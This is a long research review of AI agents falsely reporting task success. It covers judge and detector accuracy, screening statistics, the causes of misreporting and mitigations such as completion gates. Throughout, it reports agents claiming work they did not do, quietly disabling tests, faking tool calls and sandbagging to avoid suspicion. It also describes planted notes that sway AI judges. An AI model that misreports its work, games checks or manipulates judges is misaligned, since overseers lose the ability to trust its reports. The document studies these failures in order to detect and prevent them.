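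For comparison, the team gave the same model the same reports and records with one plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 randomly sampled coding reports. The percentages below are theirs, and the counts follow from them:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
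| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector caught the "infinite scroll" claim described earlier, which the plain prompt missed. Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from the procedure. The test doesn't show which part was responsible, because the plain prompt lacked both the taxonomy and the structured output.

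These scores measure agreement with human annotators who read the same kind of records as the detector. If the records support a claim that is false in the live system, the annotators and the detector can both accept it. The team also excluded claims that the annotators couldn't settle, and unfaithful claims that nobody extracted from a report don't count as misses. The results would probably be worse in everyday use, where some claims can't be settled and some records are missing.

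### Why the two studies disagree

FaithDetector's results don't refute Advani's, because the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | GPT-6 Astra |
| Question | Did the agent complete the whole task? | Do the records support this claim? |
| Evidence | The transcript, or parts of it | The report and the work records that preceded it |
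| Ground truth | The benchmark's check of the final state | Annotators' reading of the records |
| Material | Simulated customer service | Real coding sessions |

A judge's accuracy probably depends heavily on the question and the ground truth. If an agent refunds the wrong booking and reports that refund accurately, a judge has to work out which booking was the right one to catch the error. FaithDetector has a narrower task, and annotators had already found evidence in the records for every claim in its test. Most of Advani's prompts also limited the judge's reply to a verdict and a confidence score, which left the non-reasoning models no room to work through the evidence.

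More recent results suggest that AI judges can assess whole outcomes fairly well in some settings. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), judges decided whether web agents had succeeded in 292 runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.87, GPT-5.6 reached 0.91 without extended reasoning and 0.92 with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.93. Some of the improvement over Advani's judges may come from easier runs rather than newer models, since Kev-4B, a small model that returns only probabilities, reached 0.89 on the same runs. The runs also weren't limited to the hard cases, in which the agent failed but claimed success.

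*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 runs by phone agents. The best judge, which used a simple prompt and a sample of screenshots, agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. Showing a judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points. Judges built on one model tended to reject successful runs, while those built on another tended to accept failed ones, so two judges with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how many false reports they let through.

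A judge can also inspect the system itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to search the web, query databases and examine files. This raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. The judges ran on GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so newer models may do better.

A fair comparison would test all the methods on the same reports. Researchers could run GPT-6 Astra on tau2-bench with and without the tool records, each time asking about the whole outcome in one run and about each claim in another. They could also train Advani's classifier on some of the coding reports and test it on others from different projects. People would need to check the claims, the final state and any suspected errors in the benchmark. The test set should contain true successes, false successes and admitted failures in realistic proportions,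 and researchers should set each method's cut-off before seeing the test results.

### A judge can flag a false report by luck

High recall doesn't prove that a judge has detected anything. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. He planted one fault in each of 300 copies of correct runs and compared the judges' verdicts on the faulty copies with their verdicts on the originals. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

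A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these invisible faults, depending on the kind. It couldn't have detected them, because the text it read was identical to that from the correct run. It just flagged many replies, including 33% of those from correct runs. When the same model (Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024) saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 invisible faults and none of 100 correct runs.

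But it was poor at checking the reply against those steps. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, and the judge caught nine. In one that it missed, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although the records showed no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. A newer model might do better, but anyone using a judge to screen reports should explicitly ask it to compare the report with the records, and test it on invented claims.

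A note addressed to the judge can also change its verdict. Subramanian added one to the wrong answer in comparisons between two answers. The note reversed a correct verdict in 0.4% to 2.3% of cases for the Claude and GPT-5.6 judges, but in 49% for Mercury-Decide, one of the inexpensive models that return only probabilities. The test did not use agent reports, but an agent could include a similar note in its report.

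Passing flagged reports to a second judge creates a different problem, because the flag may sway that judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. Although the judges could run code and query databases, the note led them to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run anyway. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure misled judges more than false notes of success.

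A second judge that knows a report has been flagged may therefore confirm a false alarm. It is safer to send the second judge the report without the flag or the first judge's reasons, mixed with reports that the first judge passed.

### What a screen finds and misses

Suppose a company has 10,000 reports of success, of which 700 are false. That is close to the 7% estimated earlier for tau2-bench. It uses a classifier that performs as well as Advani's did in testing, where flagging the top 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes. The results depend on how many reports the company is willing to review:

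| Reports flagged | Recall | False reports found | False reports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51% | 357 | 343 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 504 | 196 | 496 |
| 2,000 | 89% | 623 | 77 | 1,377 |

Reviewing 1,000 flagged reports finds 504 false ones, whereas reviewing 1,000 at random would find about 70. About half of these flags are false alarms, so the company shouldn't automatically reject flagged work. Flagging 2,000 reports instead of 1,000 doubles the reviewing but finds only 119 more false ones.

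If the agents improve and fewer reports are false, the same classifier becomes less precise. When it flags 1,000 reports, it wrongly flags 5.3% of the true ones. If only 200 of the 10,000 reports were false and these rates held, it would catch 144 of the false reports (72%) and wrongly flag about 523 true ones. Its precision would fall from 50% to 22%.

The classifier probably has a smaller advantage over the best judge than Advani reports, which is four to eight times as many false successes found for the same amount of reviewing. The comparison is unfair to the judge because, as the published precision and recall figures imply, false successes made up about 45% of its test runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The best judge found 13%. The classifier's advantage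 is probably still real, because the AUROCs also favour it and don't depend on the proportion of false successes.

Choosing the cut-off takes as much care as choosing the model. In Subramanian's web-agent test, two of the inexpensive models, Jev 1.14 and DReX v1.5, had similar AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88. But at the default cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of the runs that Jev passed as successful had failed, compared with 41% of those that DReX passed. Jev was stricter, and also rejected nearly half of the runs that had succeeded. A company has to choose the cut-off using labelled reports from its own agents.

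Kirgis and colleagues describe how to get such labels. Someone reads example transcripts, turns a broad question such as "did the agent fail?" into precise criteria, and has an AI judge apply them. People then check the judge's labels on transcripts not used to write the criteria. The researchers also advise confirming that the log contains everything the judge needs, including the agent's full instructions.

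They recommend matching the design to its purpose. If the aim is to find rare, serious events such as a deleted database, the judge should miss as few as possible, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. Estimating how one thing affects another takes more care, since both misses and false alarms can distort the result.

### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Reviewing only the flagged reports can't show how many reports are false overall. In the example, reviewers would confirm that 504 of the 1,000 flagged reports were false. That 50.4% is the classifier's precision, and it is far higher than the true rate of 7%. Dividing 504 by all 10,000 reports gives 5%, which is only a minimum because the classifier may have missed some false reports. Reviewers would find the same 504 whether the classifier had caught 90% of 560 false reports or half of 1,008.

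A random sample solves this, provided that every report has the same chance of selection and someone checks each selected report thoroughly. If $x$ of $n$ sampled reports are false, the estimated rate is $\hat{p} = x/n$. A standard 95% range for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

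Seven false reports in a sample of 100 give an estimate of 7%, with a range of about 3.4% to 13.7%. Among 10,000 reports, that could mean 340 to 1,370 false ones. A sample of 100 is enough to show a problem, but not to tell whether a new model has reduced the rate from 7% to 5%. Narrowing the range to about two percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 625 reports.

A sample can contain no false reports even when some exist. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains no false reports is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 300$, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a clean sample of 300 puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately $3/n$. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but by a slightly stricter calculation its true false-alarm rate could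 be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could then be as low as 55%.

A company can combine the two methods by reviewing every flagged report and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it reviews the 1,000 flagged reports and finds 504 false ones, then checks 300 of the other 9,000 and finds seven. Seven in 300 is 2.3%, which implies about 210 false reports among the 9,000. The estimated total is 714 false reports, or 7.1% of all reports, with a range of about 6.1% to 9.3%. The classifier's estimated recall in actual use is $504/714$, or 71%.

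Using all 1,300 reviews on a random sample would measure the rate slightly more precisely, with a range of about 5.7% to 8.5%, but it would find only about 91 false reports, compared with 511 for the combined method.

The calculation accounts only for chance differences between samples. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the false reports, the estimate will be about a fifth too low, however large the sample. They should therefore check the state of the system where they can, rather than accept an AI judge's verdict. They should also keep a separate count of the reports they can't settle. If a sample of 100 contains seven false reports and five undetermined ones, between 7% and 12% of the reports in the sample are false. The company also needs a new sample whenever the model, the tools or the mix of tasks changes, since each of these can change the rate of false reports.

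### Actions to check every time

Screening suits work in which the company can tolerate some missed errors. In the example, 196 of the 9,000 unflagged reports, or 2.2%, are false. If a check costs $5, checking an unflagged report is worthwhile when an undetected false one would cost more than about $230. Checking every small refund might therefore not be worthwhile, but checking every $10,000 transfer would be.

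The 2.2% is also an average. A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of routine refunds may miss a much larger share of false reports about unusual transfers, and a random sample of 300 may not include any of them. For payments, deletions, security fixes and anything else that is expensive or hard to reverse, the company should check the state of the system after every action, whatever score the report receives. It should check soon enough to recall a payment or restore a backup.

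## Confabulation or strategic misreporting

A check against the records can show that a report is false, but not why the agent wrote it. Knowing the cause helps predict whether the agent will misreport again. An agent that has lost track of its work should report accurately once it has the right records, but one that hides failures on purpose may keep hiding them.

Some false reports come from false tool results, as when a mail tool returns "sent" without sending anything. The harder cases are those where the agent's input contradicted its claim or contained nothing to support it.

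### Three explanations and what each predicts

Confabulation means filling a gap in information with a plausible but false account, without internally representing it as false. A language model generates likely text, and "Done, the issue is closed" is a likely reply to a request to close an issue, whether or not the agent made a tool call first.

A different view is that agents learn to misreport during training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If graders gave high scores to work that only looked successful, the model would learn to make its work look successful, without needing any intention to mislead.

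Unlike confabulation, strategic misreporting requires the agent to represent the truth, for example that three of the twelve invoices are still unread, and to report something else because that serves a goal, such as a better score.

| | Gap-filling | Learned habit | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about it afterwards | The answer depends on what is in the model's input, and may be a new invention | The agent often admits the gap, because answering a direct question differs from writing a report | The agent admits the gap only when denial no longer pays |
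| Incentives or oversight change | Little effect, unless the agent also gets better information | Little effect until someone retrains the model | False reports increase when they pay and decrease when detection is likely |
| Reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working) | Treats the false claim as true | Argues for success, or never raises the question | May state the truth and a reason to hide it |
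| Errors that bring no benefit | Common | Less common, since errors lean towards apparent success | Rare |

These predictions overlap. A strategic agent may confess at once if it expects the log to show that its claim was false, and a habit of misreporting may appear only in situations that resemble training. The same agent can also confabulate one detail and hide another.

### The o3 investigation

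In an early and well-documented case, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 frequently told users that it had run code, although it had no tools in these tests and couldn't run any. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, conducted the tests, and Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3.

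In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and said it had tested the number with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 maintained that it had run the test and said it had made a mistake copying the result into the chat. When the user asked for the real prime, o3 said it was lost because the Python session had closed. In other conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

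The team looked for more cases by having another AI model talk to o3 and try to elicit claims about running code. They also tested other OpenAI models and found that reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-series models.

Chowdhury and colleagues considered several familiar causes. The model might be hallucinating, or going along with users whose questions assumed it could run code. Its training might have rewarded claims that the grader couldn't check. It might also have trained with tools and then behaved as if it still had them. None of these explained why reasoning models did worse, so the team added two hypotheses about how such models work:

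- Training that rewards only correct final answers gives no credit for admitting that a problem is too hard, so it may encourage guessing. Pretending to run code might even help a model reach the right answer on some problems.
- Developers usually remove a model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asks how o3 got its number, the model can't look back at the reasoning that produced it, and has to come up with a plausible account.

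The missing reasoning would explain the excuses about copying errors and closed sessions more simply than a cover-up would, although they look like one. The conversation already contained a claim that o3 had run a test, and each new excuse kept the story consistent. The conversations aren't enough to determine whether the model represented the story as false.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, cited by Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is important evidence for the learned habit because OpenAI could examine the training, but it is the developer's diagnosis rather than a comparison of models trained with different graders. Both causes could have contributed, with training making the first false claim more likely and the missing reasoning leading to the defences that followed.

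### Why training might reward the appearance of success

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a broader version of this argument in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes from a jumble of "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb, along with motivated reasoning and confabulation. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

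Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the task was done. In another, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones, so the existing tests passed. In its summary, the agent described the leftover code as deliberate support for "backward compatibility".

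These are one person's observations of models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt also notes that he gives agents unusually difficult jobs with little supervision, where he expects the problem to be worse.

The reasoning behind the argument can be put in simple terms. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work and $a$ points for an honest report of partial work. It catches a false report of finished work with probability $p$, and gives it nothing. A false report then scores better on average whenever

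$$1 - p > a.$$

If an honest report of partial work earns half a point, the grader has to catch at least half of the false reports to remove the advantage of lying. A grader that reads only the report will rarely catch any. Finishing the work would score as well as lying about it, but would take far more effort on a long job.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could go wrong here, one of which is specification gaming, where an agent satisfies its developers' measure of success without achieving what they wanted. In this case, false reports would have earned high scores during training, so the agent would have learned to write them.

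In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong goal because training never distinguished it from the right one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right rather than to collect a coin. An agent might similarly learn to report that work is done rather than to do it. If its training tasks were so easy that it always did the work it reported, both goals would have earned the same scores. The difference would appear only on a later job, one long or tedious enough for the agent to stop early.

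Training records could distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming should leave false reports with high scores in the records, while goal misgeneralisation could occur without any false reports in training. OpenAI's account of o3 points to specification gaming. For the newer models in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues offer both as possible explanations and say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their study.

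Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training can teach models to oversell their work. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes a small experiment that trained models on a word game where neighbouring words had to form a common phrase. The models learned to fool the grader by stressing how common their phrases were, even when they weren't, and usually didn't mention this tactic in their reasoning. The game was a much simpler setting than a long coding job.

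The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Smyth and colleagues argue that false claims become more tempting as the work gets harder, and cite METR's finding that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks. But in the AppWorld runs that Advani studied, agents declared success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on medium ones and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, runs that ended in false success averaged 23 calls, compared with 37 for admitted failures. Those agents may have stopped before anything went visibly wrong, which fits confabulation better than an attempt to avoid hard work. The models in Advani's study are old. Harder tasks can also still produce more false claims overall, because agents fail them more often.

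### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A learned habit and a strategy can produce the same false report. One way to tell them apart is to change what the model believes will be rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with intermediate versions of o3 that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example.

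Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise, or break it to complete the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
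| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying figures in regulatory reports. The late version again responded to its beliefs about the grader much more than the early version did.

The comparison between the two copies matters because a model may assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues gave the leadership the opposite preference so that they could tell which one the model followed. They also ran simpler tests with harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership and even a fictional EU law. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

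Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A fixed habit of sounding successful wouldn't explain a difference of 78 points between copies of the same model. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would mark an unfinished task as failed. It described its plan as "explicit deception", broke the promise and didn't tell the user. This matches strategic misreporting in almost every detail, although Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript as a clear example.

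The percentages don't describe any released model, because the versions tested had no safety training and the researchers had implanted false beliefs in them. Breaking a promise about a tool also isn't the same as falsely reporting a finished job. But the experiment shows that ordinary training for capability can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about what will be rewarded.

### What the agents had in front of them

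OverclaimBench provides indirect evidence about what agents could have known. The tool records that contradicted each overclaim were already in the model's input, but a model can fail to use a record it has. Smyth and colleagues didn't question the agents afterwards, so the study can't show whether any agent internally represented its report as false.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have read it all about as often as agents that had read nearly everything. This counts against simple forgetfulness as the usual explanation. An agent that has read 235 of 240 files could easily overlook the last five, so if forgetfulness were the usual cause, false claims of a complete review should be most common when the review was nearly complete.

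Delegation makes it harder to tell confabulation from strategic misreporting. Smyth and colleagues ran an additional 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, telling the agents to use subagents in half the runs and forbidding it in the others. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The share of incomplete reviews whose reports explicitly claimed full coverage fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share whose reports left out the gap roughly doubled. An agent that relies on subagents may lack information about what they missed. The two groups of incomplete reviews also differ, since delegation presumably fixed the easier ones.

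Within each family, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the reader when a review was incomplete. If agents were planning their deceptions, one might expect more capable models to behave differently, though a model could also use its ability to conclude that honesty serves it better.

The clearest evidence of gap-filling comes from the faulty proof described earlier, which models approved after correcting the faulty step without saying so. They wrote that every step was justified, although that step was the only one in the file without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. The models had nothing obvious to gain from approving the proof, since finding the fault was part of their task.

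Missing records might cause the same problem. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development company Quarterback, describes an agent that replied "Done — issue #377 is now closed" without making a tool call. This happened only in long sessions, where the software had compressed earlier work into short summaries. In fresh sessions, the same model made the calls and reported correctly.

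Cavale's team suspected that the agent could no longer distinguish completed actions from descriptions of them, so they added a text marker to each summary to list the tools the agent had used. The agent began writing the markers itself without using the tools. The software then stored these false markers in later summaries, where they looked exactly like real ones. The account gives no counts and comes from someone who sells a related product. Still, the compressed history gave the agent a clear pattern to copy, and it's hard to see why an agent would have more reason to lie in a long session than in a short one.

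### Reasoning traces that argue, omit or conceal

A reasoning trace sometimes records how an agent arrived at a false report. Advani read traces from Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which declared success in 79% of its tau2-bench failures. The model argued that the requested action should have worked, then told the customer it had, without checking the state of the system. Its most distinctive phrases in these cases included "successfully" and "inform the customer".

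The model seems to have reasoned its way to a false conclusion rather than hidden a failure it had recognised. This fits both gap-filling and a learned habit of looking for reasons to declare success. Advani also reports that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's traces averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, compared with 486 for other models. The difference is weak evidence because Qwen3-Max-Thinking may write long traces whatever the outcome.

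Other traces are harder to explain without some awareness of wrongdoing. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found a severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. These agents had considered the rule before breaking it, although that doesn't prove that every false sentence in their reports was deliberate.

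The strongest evidence for strategic concealment comes from agents trying to beat a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card describing a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face attack, mentioned earlier, also suggest concealment. Smyth and colleagues report clear evidence of them in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and say that the agents that tried out ways of tampering expected the scorer to read their transcripts. An agent that prepares false evidence for an inspection it expects is responding to oversight, which confabulation alone wouldn't explain.

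But traces are incomplete records. In tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without stating any reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite an internal monitor for Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

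A model's stated reason isn't necessarily the real cause. The model may consider several options, settle on one in its reasoning trace and then do something else. If it states a plan to deceive in the trace, that is good evidence that it represented the deception, but the absence of such a statement doesn't rule this out.

### Why a later admission is weak evidence

When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had completed all his instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who works at an AI company found this encouraging and argued that current AIs generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't strategically cover them up. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes, and mostly agreed that they don't strategically hide them. Another commenter thought he was too generous, because an agent doing its best to produce whatever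 training rewarded would behave much the same way.

An agent's quick admission that its report was false is some evidence against a determined cover-up, but weaker evidence about what the agent represented internally when it wrote the report. A direct question gives the agent a reason to reread its transcript, so it may discover only then that the report doesn't match what it did. The question can also suggest an answer. Greenblatt found that an agent sometimes took "please look for issues" as a hint that there was one, and in one case it kept asking him where the problem was when there wasn't any.

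An admission can also contain a made-up motive. Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user* summarises a case from The Register in which Gemini 3 Flash told a retired software tester that it had saved his medical information. When he challenged it, the model said it had made this up to "placate" him. According to Practically Networked's *A user says Google Gemini lied about saving his medical data*, it said that its system had identified his need for a "Sanctuary" and a "Success", and that it had taken a shortcut to lower his stress.

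The admission that the data wasn't saved can be checked against the account, but the story about the motive can't. Greenblatt had a similar exchange with Opus 4.5, which invented time limits as a reason to stop work and later said it had been looking for an excuse to finish. He doubted that this explanation was much more informative than a guess from a different AI that had read the transcript.

Results from OpenAI's work on "confessions" give a rough idea of how often an admission is wrong. The company trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own misconduct, a method it introduced in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). On five tests of hallucination, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the results included:

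| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed in 93% of the cases where it had hallucinated, but also in 21% of the cases where it hadn't. About 22% of its confessions were false. At the same rates, two-thirds would have been false if only one answer in ten had contained a hallucination. The tests didn't involve reports of completed work, and a model without this training might confess more or less readily. The results still show why a researcher needs to ask the same question after both successful and failed runs. A researcher also can't expect a model to confess to behaviour it doesn't recognise as wrong.

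### The case against inferring intent from a mismatch

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist whose experience came up in the LessWrong discussion, wrote that Claude had faked results in a paper, "hoping I wouldn't notice". The altered plots were evidence that the results were wrong, but not that the model hoped he wouldn't notice. He described Claude as if it were a dishonest colleague, which is a natural way to describe a misleading agent.

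Establishing strategic misreporting requires evidence that the agent had the relevant information, internally represented the work as unfinished when it wrote the report, and wrote the falsehood because of what this would achieve. A mismatch between the log and the report establishes none of these. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues separate some of the necessary evidence by recording what was true in the environment, what the model saw, which actions it attempted, which ones took effect and what it told the user. If the agent never opened a database, a fact stored there can show that its report was false, but not that the agent was dishonest.

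Comparing plans with actions has the same limitation. *SPADE-Bench* (Bu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tests for spontaneous strategic deception by scoring the difference between an agent's declared plan and its actual tool calls. As Smyth and colleagues describe it, the test puts agents under pressure and uses simulated tools. A difference shows that the agent didn't do what it had announced, but the agent could have changed its mind for a good reason, forgotten the plan, or never intended to follow it. If the agent openly reports the change, there may be no false report. A SPADE-Bench score is therefore more informative about strategy when the difference depends on who is watching or what the agent stands to gain.

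*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) more directly separates honesty from accuracy. The researchers first ask a model what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A wrong answer that matches the stated belief is an error, while a statement that contradicts it counts as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The same distinction would help in assessing agents' reports, but because MASK puts models under pressure, its results are a poor guide to how often agents lie unprompted. The method also assumes that the model's first answer reveals what it believes.

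### Which explanation fits which case

Confabulation best explains false details about missing or poorly remembered work, especially when the error brings no benefit. For example, one agent falsely claimed to have closed an issue after its history had been compressed. In another case, models silently corrected a proof. Confabulation also fits the Replit agent's false claim that its database couldn't be restored, because that claim made the agent look worse.

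A learned habit better explains polished reports on unfinished jobs, such as the file reviews in OverclaimBench and the failed setup script. The agents had evidence that the work was unfinished, usually made it look better than it was, and were not told to hide anything. Gap-filling may still supply the details, with training making them more flattering.

Strategic misreporting fits cases where agents changed their behaviour because they expected to be checked, such as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face attack. The evidence for it is strongest when agents are working against a grader or monitor, and much weaker in ordinary work. The o3 conversations remain ambiguous because OpenAI's account explains why the model might have made the first false claim, but not what the model represented internally while defending that claim.

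### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could help distinguish confabulation from strategic misreporting by copying a run just before the agent writes its report. Suppose the agent has opened nine of twelve invoices. One copy writes the report as usual, and the other gets a neutral request to list every invoice it has opened. If the report claims all twelve and the list is also wrong, the agent has probably lost track. If the list is right, ignorance can't easily explain the false report. Researchers could also make the same request after runs in which the agent opened all twelve, to measure how often it leaves out invoices it did open.

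Another copy of the agent could receive a list of the three unopened invoices before writing its report. If the agent makes false claims because it is filling gaps, the list should remove most of them. If they persist, the agent has either a strong habit of declaring success or a reason to mislead. Ko and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave search agents a ledger. It helped one agent far more than another, so the explanation for false claims may differ between models.

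To test whether an agent misreports out of habit or as a strategy, researchers need to change its incentives without changing what it can see. Zhang and colleagues pair each pressured task in AgentDecept with a clean version, but some of their pressures, such as query limits and altered databases, also make the task harder or hide information. So a lower rate of false reports in the clean version wouldn't show that the agent had been lying to gain something.

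Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that graders compare reports with logs and reward disclosed gaps, while users prefer a confident summary. A second copy would learn the reverse. Both would then review the same files with the same prompt. Equally misleading reports would suggest a habit, while a large difference would show that beliefs about the grader mattered. Telling the agent about the grader in the prompt would be less reliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the answer that made it look well behaved.

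This test would also need the neutral question about which files the agent had read. Otherwise, the copy that expected a check might report more accurately only because it had done the review more carefully.

Researchers could also compare an agent's errors about details that affect how good its work looks, such as how many files it read, with its errors about details that don't, such as the order in which it opened them. An agent that fills gaps should make mistakes about both, and should sometimes understate its work. An agent with a habit of seeking apparent success should tend to overstate it.

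To test the claim about training, developers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also reads the log. If the first model's reports on new tasks were more misleading than the second's, that would be direct evidence that the grader caused the problem. Developers could also search their existing training records for false reports that earned high scores, which is the most practical way to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation.

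## Reducing false reports through completion gates, prompts and training

A company can reduce false reports without first determining why its agents write them. Any operator can change an agent's harness or instructions, but monitoring a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself, and usually only the developer can change what the model has learned.

### Completion gates

In the basic agent loop, a run ends when the model stops asking for tools. A completion gate is a rule in the harness that treats the closing message as a request to finish, and refuses it until named checks pass. A simple version works like this:

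1. Before the run, someone turns the user's request into post-conditions and stores them where the agent can't edit them.
2. When the agent asks to finish, the harness saves the exact version of the work, such as a commit.
3. The harness runs every check on that version and records "passed", "failed" or "could not run".
4. If a check fails, the harness returns the output to the agent and lets it continue, up to a fixed number of attempts. After the last attempt, it marks the job "failed".
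5. If a check can't run, perhaps because a server is down, the harness tries it again later. If it still can't run, the harness marks the job "unverified", names the check and the reason, and passes the job to a person.
6. If every check passes, the harness marks the job "done".
7. Whatever the outcome, the harness fills in the facts it has on record, such as the commit, the test counts and whether the push succeeded. The agent's own account appears separately, under its own label.

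The harness needs a separate result, distinct from pass and fail, for a check that can't run. If it counted the check as a pass, an agent could finish by breaking the checker, and if it counted it as a failure, the agent might try to fix code that already worked.

In the constructed nightly export example, this gate would have caught the failed push and rerun the tests on the final commit. It would have caught the missing chat message only if someone had listed the message as a check. If the list also included a check that the export contains every order, the job would stay "unverified" until an export ran, because nobody can confirm that earlier.

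Filling in facts from records would prevent only some errors. In the taxonomy by Yang and colleagues, wrong numbers, wrong check results and results credited to the wrong version account for at most 44 of the 339 claims (13%). The largest group, 110 claims, involved work with a part missing or still wrong, and a gate detects the problem only if one of its checks covers that part.

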